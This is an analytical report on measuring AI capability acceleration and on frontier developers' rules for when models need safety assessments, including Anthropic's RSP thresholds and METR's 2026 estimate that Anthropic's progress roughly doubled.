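The three results are not fully independent, because the ECI includes benchmarks that are also in the mathematics index. Researchers also knew about the rise of reasoning models when they chose the curves, so the split benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the split may not identify the cause of the acceleration. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may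 not extend to work that is harder to check.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Progress there may really have been steady, because recent training has not focused on coding with so few attempts and no tools. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little power to detect a change.

### Why a change in slope is harder to detect

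A fitted slope becomes much more precise as a series gets longer, because the series includes more models spread over more time. Halving the length of a series with evenly spaced releases makes the slope's standard error about 2.8 times as large. Testing for acceleration means estimating one slope before the change and another after it, each from a shorter series.

In the ten-step example, the line fitted to all eleven scores rises by 1.5 points per version, with a standard error of 0.15. The slopes of separate lines fitted to the first six versions and the last five have standard errors of 0.38 and 0.51. The difference between these slopes has a standard error of 0.63, about four times that of the overall slope. An acceleration would be detectable with 80% power only if the rate rose by 1.8 points per version, from 1.5 to 3.3. A test can therefore fail to detect a doubling of the rate of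 improvement even when the overall improvement is clear.

Searching for the date of the change makes false alarms more likely, because chance variation usually makes some date look like a break. Ho and colleagues tested such a search on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months if all models accelerated. But when nothing had changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. On real data, the search found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That was just below the twofold threshold they had set for an acceleration.

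A single model well above the trend changes the fitted rate of progress little. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses Anthropic's internal version of the index, on which Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make about six months of progress in two. At 14 points a year, that four-month lead equals 4.7 ECI points. If a model that far above the trend had come two months after the last record in the September data, the fitted rate would have risen only from 14.2 to 15.1 points a year.

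### Counting only record-setting models

Trend estimates for the best available AI often include only models that beat every earlier score when they were released. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend, but it can leave long gaps between data points and give a few models a large influence on the estimate.

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, record scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning series begins with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose score of 126.2 remained the record until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4 Turbo missed the record by 0.2 points, a gap far smaller than the width of GPT-4's interval, which was more than 9 points.

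Excluding GPT-4 raises the estimated rate of improvement for non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning models' rate to theirs falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Progress may therefore have sped up in early 2024, before the first reasoning models, which would be consistent with the break that Ho and colleagues found in April of that year. Epoch AI's earlier study also included a 2022 score for GPT-3.5, so its ECI result may depend less on GPT-4.

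Counting only record scores favours lucky ones, as does choosing the best of several runs. A lucky record can also prevent a later, better model from counting as a record. A constant bias raises the trend line without changing its slope, but if more developers compete for the record over time, luck inflates the highest score more and the slope becomes too steep.

A line fitted only to record scores can ignore periods without a record. The last record in the September data was Claude Fable 5's 162.5 on June 9. None of the 20 models listed after it scored higher, so the fit ignores the two months to August 13, even though the trend line had reached 164.5 by then.

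In the April study, Epoch AI tried three alternatives to counting each record once. The first used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The second used the best available score on every day, so a long wait for a new record counted as slow progress. The third joined successive records with straight lines and took a value from those lines for each day, so that a burst of releases didn't by itself look like faster progress. The study's main conclusions held under all three.

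## Rules for when a new model needs a full safety assessment

A full safety assessment of an AI model can take specialists about a month, so developers don't repeat it for every update. They need a rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to require a new assessment. As with drug trials, the choice of reference model for the comparison determines whether a series of small changes can go unnoticed.

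### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, had two stages of testing. Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". If it was, Anthropic had to carry out a new comprehensive assessment of whether the model was safely below certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons.

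Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model was notably more capable if it met at least one of two criteria:

- It was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which the policy defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has the same wording. Finetuning is further training after the main training run (pretraining), and elicitation means getting better performance from a finished model, for example with better prompts. Anthropic had no good measure of these improvements, so it counted calendar time. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment at any time. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing.

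Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles training compute and also finds an algorithm that needs half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

Suppose each new release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before:

| Release | Compared with the last assessed model | Compared with the previous release |
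|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Third | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Fourth | 5.1 times | 1.5 times |

Under Anthropic's rule, the fourth release triggers an assessment and then becomes the new reference model. If the reference were always the previous release, no release would ever meet the compute criterion, even after ten releases had increased effective compute 58-fold. The six-month criterion would fail in the same way if every release restarted the six-month period.

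Even with the right reference, a model can be well past the fourfold mark by the time the developer assesses it. If one release reaches 3.9 times the reference and the next reaches 3.9 times the first, the second is about 15 times the reference. The developer can avoid this by checking during training and stopping to test as soon as the model reaches the fourfold mark.

### Objections to the wording and timing

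Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments "routinely" without giving an interval. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) objected that this didn't guarantee a comprehensive assessment every six months. If Anthropic checked every two months, for example, one check could fall at 5.5 months, too early to trigger a comprehensive assessment, and the next at 7.5 months. The comprehensive assessment could then take another month.

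A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the new policy, replied that the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention, but wanted Anthropic to say so directly. The main complaint was that unclear wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the company has committed to.

Stein-Perlman also considered the rule weaker than the original 2023 version. That version required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to cover finetuning and other improvements. Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of evaluations under the old rule finished three days late, which gave the teams time to improve their elicitation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),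 the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

A longer interval also makes the difference between two models easier to detect. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models take about three to six months to make a reliably detectable gain, so a three-month interval is often too short.

But a longer interval also lets models improve more between tests. Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but would be too long once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing every final model before release would solve this problem, but it would delay releases and encourage companies to rush the tests.

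### What compute can and can't measure

A developer knows from its own records how much compute it used to train a model. That figure has no question-sampling or run-to-run noise, so a 1.5-fold increase is obvious even if the resulting gain in test scores is too small to detect. The developer also knows the planned compute before training starts, so it can schedule an assessment in advance.

Effective compute has less of this advantage, because the records don't include the contribution of better algorithms. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute during pretraining from the model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science. The company called the method an open research question and said that the company might replace the measure. Stein-Perlman pointed out that effective compute inferred from benchmarks is noisy.

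Noise of this kind matters less than the choice of reference. If estimates of the ratio between two models are typically wrong by about 20%, the third release in the example above would trigger an assessment too early about 20% of the time, and the fourth would fail to trigger one about 12% of the time. The fifth release, at 7.6 times the reference, would almost certainly trigger it, so the error would usually delay the assessment by only one release. Comparing each model with the previous release, however, would prevent the assessment altogether.

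A more serious weakness is that pretraining compute doesn't include later improvements. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold. Together they give growth of about 11.8-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes 6.7 months. At that pace, the six-month criterion would usually be met first, so the compute criterion would matter mainly for unusually large jumps.

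Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining contribute another threefold a year. In six months, all three sources of progress would multiply to about 5.9-fold. If improvements after pretraining came twice as fast, at ninefold a year, the total would be 10.3-fold, but the compute criterion would include only 3.4-fold and the elapsed time would still be six months. This gap has become more important with reasoning models, which rely more on reinforcement learning after pretraining.

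The original policy included a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a dangerous level of capability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit the next step to less than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

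### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, about two and a half months after Opus 4. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), that it planned "substantially larger improvements" in the coming weeks. The *System Card Addendum* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, classed it as an incremental improvement that met neither criterion relative to Opus 4. The addendum gives no estimate of effective compute, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to the fourfold limit.

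No new assessment was required, but Anthropic ran automated tests. It left out trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour), and new tests by government partners. It also skipped one of its two suites of AI research tasks and gave low priority to saturated tests.

The results below come from the addendum and from a list of public benchmark scores that Willison compiled from Anthropic's announcement:

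| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 39.2% | 43.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| TAU-bench, airline tasks | 59.6% | 56.0% |
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, average solved out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), solved out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Speedup of a computing routine | 72.65 times | 58.47 times |
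| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |

Most of the changes from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 are too small to distinguish from chance. By Wang's rule, the gain on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 2.0 points if each model answered once, so the gain is one standard error (z = 1.0). On GPQA Diamond, z is about 0.5. On Cybench, even if Opus 4.1 solved every task that Opus 4 did plus two more, equally capable models that differed on two tasks would have a one in four chance of both differences favouring the new model.

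Taken together, the public benchmarks are slightly better evidence of progress. Of the eight scores on Willison's list, seven rose and one fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, seven or more would rise 3.5% of the time. But Anthropic chose which benchmarks to publish, and the eight aren't entirely independent.

The clearest change was in how the model responded to harmful requests. The share of harmful responses fell from 2.7% to 1.2%, which gives a z of 2.9 even if Anthropic's margins of ±0.43 and ±0.29 points are single standard errors. This 1.5-point drop is the same size as each step in the ten-step example, but it was easier to detect because harmful responses are rare. It shows a change in what the model was willing to do rather than what it was able to do.

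Mowshowitz wrote in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that most of the differences in the safety tests looked like measurement error. Mowshowitz agreed that very small updates shouldn't need a full assessment, but found Anthropic's criteria "a little loose" in practice. User reports suggested that coding had improved more than the benchmarks indicated. The coding company Windsurf found a gain on its own test about as large as the one from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. A tester of online research tasks found that both versions of Opus had the same average score, but that Opus 4.1 did better on numerical work and worse on qualitative reasoning.

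Opus 4 was both the previous release and the last fully assessed model, so the choice between these two references made no difference for Opus 4.1. The references would have differed for another small update, because the previous release would then have been Opus 4.1. The voluntary tests didn't amount to a comprehensive assessment, so Opus 4 remained the reference model and the six-month period didn't restart.

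### Which side has to prove its case

Under its policy, Anthropic handled uncertainty in opposite ways at the two stages of assessment. In a comprehensive assessment, the company had to show that a model was safely below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen the safeguards. In the preliminary assessment, a model needed more testing only if it met one of the criteria, so a model with inconclusive capability measurements could go without further testing until the six months were up.

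A rule modelled on non-inferiority trials would require the developer to show that the gain is small before skipping the assessment. The whole confidence interval for the gain would have to lie below a chosen margin. For Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from about −1.9 to +5.9 points. With a margin of 5 points, Anthropic would have had to carry out the assessment, even though the measured gain wasn't statistically significant. A larger or less noisy test could have narrowed the interval enough to justify skipping it.

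A rule that requires a full safety assessment unless tests rule out a large capability gain would be expensive if the tests were small, since almost every update would require an assessment. But it would give developers a reason to make their tests more precise. Under a rule that requires a full assessment only when tests show a statistically significant gain, a developer with noisier tests has fewer assessments to carry out.

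### Risk Reports and their timing

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the fourfold rule with regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these go further than system cards, the safety documents for individual models, by assessing the overall level of risk. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all publicly deployed models and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

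A regular schedule doesn't depend on detecting a difference between two models. Ten small updates released within six months will all appear in the next Risk Report if Anthropic still deploys them publicly on the report's coverage date. That date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the coverage date might not appear in a Risk Report for almost seven months.

Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two cases:

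- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The policy gives no numerical definition of "significantly," and Anthropic makes the judgment itself. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

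A risk analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, so the reference group for these extra analyses can change with every release. If Anthropic publishes a risk analysis for each slightly better model, that model joins the group, and the next one requires an extra analysis only if it is significantly better than the updated group. A series of small gains might then never require an extra analysis, although the regular Risk Reports would still cover them.

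Comparing a model with the strongest one already analysed can also give a different answer from comparing it with its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, although Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic has also used a fixed reference model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Small gains from one version to the next add up under this rule, but once models are well past Opus 4.5, even one that is no better than its predecessor will need a report.

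Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes notes on the coverage of unreleased models. Version 3.4 also has a threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which depends on a trend instead of a comparison between two models.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of finetuning progress.

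If the last evaluated model is the reference, these limits produce very different schedules:

| Growth in effective compute per release | Releases until OpenAI's limit (over 2 times) | Anthropic's limit (4 times) | Google DeepMind's limit (6 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 1.2 times | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 times | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both companies later dropped the numerical limits. The April 2025 framework from OpenAI applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't cover. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

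The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts one of the most advanced models on the market. During development, the developer also runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, based for example on time or training compute. After release, it must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

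The rules differ in what they compare and in whether small gains count towards the next assessment:

| Rule | Reference | Trigger | Who judges | Do small steps accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Last fully assessed model | 4 times the effective compute, or six months | Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: Risk Reports | None | Three to six months | Anthropic | Yes, through the schedule |
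| Anthropic, version 3.4: extra analyses | All models already analysed in public | Significantly greater capability or risk | Anthropic | Only until the next public analysis |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not specified | Over 2 times the effective compute, or a breakthrough | OpenAI | Yes, if measured from the last evaluation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Fixed capability thresholds | A plausible chance of reaching one | OpenAI | Yes |
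| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Not specified | 6 times the effective compute, or three months | Google DeepMind | Yes, if measured from the last evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified for later versions | A new model, or a material improvement | Google DeepMind | Not necessarily |
| EU Code, after release | The existing case for the model's safety | New grounds for doubt, or six months | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, through the schedule |

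Where a rule treats new models and new versions differently, the developer's decision about what counts as a new model can determine whether an assessment is required. A company that releases ten small improvements as versions of one model might never make a "material" improvement in a single step, and so might never have to do an assessment. If it released the tenth as a new model, it would have to assess that model.

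The EU Code also allows lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, the developer can skip evaluation by independent outside experts. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to make the new model materially riskier.

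The Code's comparison of a new model with a reference model resembles a non-inferiority test, but it lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. Those gains add up against a fixed reference until a new model no longer qualifies, but if each newly accepted model can become the reference, the limit can rise with every release.

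## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for a doubled rate of AI progress. The threshold is meant to detect AI dramatically speeding up its own development.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its filing to go public that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the measured rate has doubled.

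### The conditions

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI to the research.
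- The new rate is also twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained without such contributions, measured over at least three model generations.
- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy defines a doubled rate as two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At a doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (nine times nine), not 18-fold. On a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, where steady progress adds the same number of points each year, a doubled rate means twice as many points a year.

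If compute still grew only threefold in the faster year, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold increase, equal to three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

A revision in July 2026 clarified that the threshold is met only if the trend itself accelerates. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old rate, and that AI's help kept it steady. Anthropic would then be improving its models twice as fast as it could without AI, but this wouldn't meet the threshold because the trend would be unchanged. In the same revision, Anthropic acknowledged that the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" had been difficult to turn into a measurable rule.

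Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them unilaterally.

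### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already looked for a change in the rate of progress on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It chose one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the rate has doubled.

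Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios of 4.28, 1.86 and 2.00. Depending on the breakpoint, the estimated increase in the rate of progress ranged from just under a doubling to more than a quadrupling.

Ratios vary this much when the later line has few models on it. Suppose each score has an independent standard error of 2 index points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the two models came out two months apart, converting the difference to a yearly rate multiplies its standard error by six, to 17 points a year. That is more than the best models on Epoch AI's index have recently gained, which is about 14 points a year.

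The error falls quickly as the later line gets longer. The table assumes a new model every two months and an old rate of exactly 10 points a year:

| Models on the later line | Months covered | Standard error of the slope (points a year) | Chance that an unchanged rate looks doubled | Power to detect a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17.0 | 28% | 9% |
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 12% | 22% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 3% | 46% |
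| 5 | 8 | 3.8 | 0.4% | 75% |
| 6 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.02% | 94% |

With only two models on the later line, the estimated rate would have a 95% range of −23 to 43 points a year even if the true rate hadn't changed. The top of that range is 4.3 times the old rate, so even a ratio of 4.28 could come from noise alone. Real data would be noisier, because the old rate has its own error. Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores also raises the risk of a false alarm, as Ho and colleagues showed in simulations.

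Anthropic cautioned that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely on the scale. It attributed the faster progress to advances that human researchers made with little help from AI, and so did not count it towards the threshold.

### What a minimum number of generations does

Requiring several generations of faster progress before raising an alarm makes a false alarm much less likely. In the example, the chance that an unchanged rate looks doubled falls from 28% with two models to 0.4% with five. But the requirement also delays detection of a real doubling. Reaching 80% power takes six models, or ten months, and ten months at the doubled rate brings as much progress as 20 months did before.

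Anthropic's minimum of three generations applies to the earlier rate, not the new one. Without it, the fastest earlier rate would come from whichever pair of neighbouring models had the gain most inflated by noise. Over ten steps at a true rate of 10 points a year, the fastest apparent rate between neighbours would average about 36 points a year, and the new rate would have to be double that. If every rate has to cover three models, the fastest averages about 23. The minimum therefore lowers the threshold, but picking the fastest of several noisy rates still sets it too high.

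The policy does not set a minimum time that the new rate must last. Anthropic can also count a doubling it expects, so it can act before the scores confirm one. This avoids the delay of waiting for more scores but relies on forecasts instead of measured scores.

### METR's estimate

Applying the rule involves three questions: whether capabilities rose, whether they rose faster than before, and whether AI caused the acceleration. The public index clearly shows that capabilities rose, and nobody disputes it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the other two questions, which are harder.

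METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work.

The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

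METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | New rate divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

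Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgment, which also draws on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers its link to broader abilities uncertain.

The main analysis is strong evidence that the rise in Anthropic's AECI scores sped up. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate of 1.9 is about four standard errors above 1, the value for an unchanged rate. The analysis can't establish whether the rate doubled, because 2 lies near the middle of the estimate's interval. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models.

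Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow future research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

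Bot Mutiny also lists problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

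### Doubts about the faster trend

A single jump can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose six models come out two months apart and improve at a steady 10 points a year, except for one extra jump of 5 points between the third and the fourth. A line fitted to the six scores rises by 17.7 points a year, almost 1.8 times the true rate. If six more models follow at the old pace, the slope of a line fitted to all 12 falls to 12.8.

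Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos. But the unreleased models continued the faster rise, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also found that these models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later progress look faster than it was. METR's estimate uses the average rate over the whole earlier period, while the policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best three generations in that period improved 20% faster than the average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

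Adding other developers' models reduces the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

A more basic difficulty is that a rate of progress is meaningful only if each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 110, 120 and 130, so that progress is steady. If an analyst counts each point above 120 twice, the scores become 100, 110, 120 and 140, and the last step is twice as large as the others. The models rank in the same order on both scales, so capability rises on both, but it accelerates only on the second.

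Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved METR's estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturation.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Detecting a faster trend doesn't establish what caused it. Epoch AI linked the acceleration in its study to reasoning models, which could have raised the rate of progress without AI doing any of the research.

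METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, a figure it describes as substantially uncertain. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI's contribution the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one.

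Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed to the faster progress. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

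In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions, and said that people find such surveys hard to answer accurately.

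A large increase in personal speed is compatible with a much smaller increase in overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
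2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. If computing power stays the same, two to three times the rate takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new rate takes more and more work. After several months of faster progress, the figure might be about ten times.

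Cotra notes that 10 times is surprisingly close to the 12 times in the staff polls. This agreement only weakly supports a doubling, because the calculation starts by assuming that AI has roughly doubled the rate, and its result changes a great deal with the assumptions. The polls are also the kind of evidence that METR considers unreliable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that less than half of the acceleration came from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, so productivity and experiment compute grow together. Experiment compute is separate from the compute used to train a model, and METR ruled out only growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

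Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and computing power for experiments doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain. If the same split applied to the part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's share would fall from 80% to 44%.

The way to count the extra computing power depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought it because AI had given researchers more ideas to test, AI was an indirect cause. Anthropic's policy lists compute among the other factors, but its test is only whether automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a share of 44% might still be enough.

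### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's public statements changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| August | The public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. |
| October 26 | The original filing warned that Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| November 2 | The first amendment added that this had already happened in the past, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
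| November 9 | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. |
| November 10 | The second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from numbers in the private report.

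No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the 1.97 figure is as uncertain as METR's own estimate from AECI scores, its standard error would have to be about 30 times smaller to distinguish the two with 80% power. The policy doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be to conclude that the rate has doubled, so two careful readers of the same data could reach opposite conclusions.

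METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. It also says that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

On November 6, before Anthropic's second amendment, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument relies on METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was the main reason it was still that fast, which appear to satisfy the policy's wording. It is stronger on the cause, where the policy requires only plausibility, than on the rate, since METR's range goes down to 1.3 and METR compares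 progress with an average earlier rate.

The baseline for the doubling also depends on when AI began to contribute significantly. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the faster progress of 2025, although it thought AI had helped the faster trend continue. If the faster rate lasted three generations before AI contributed significantly, it would become the fastest earlier rate under the policy, and progress would have to double again to meet the threshold.

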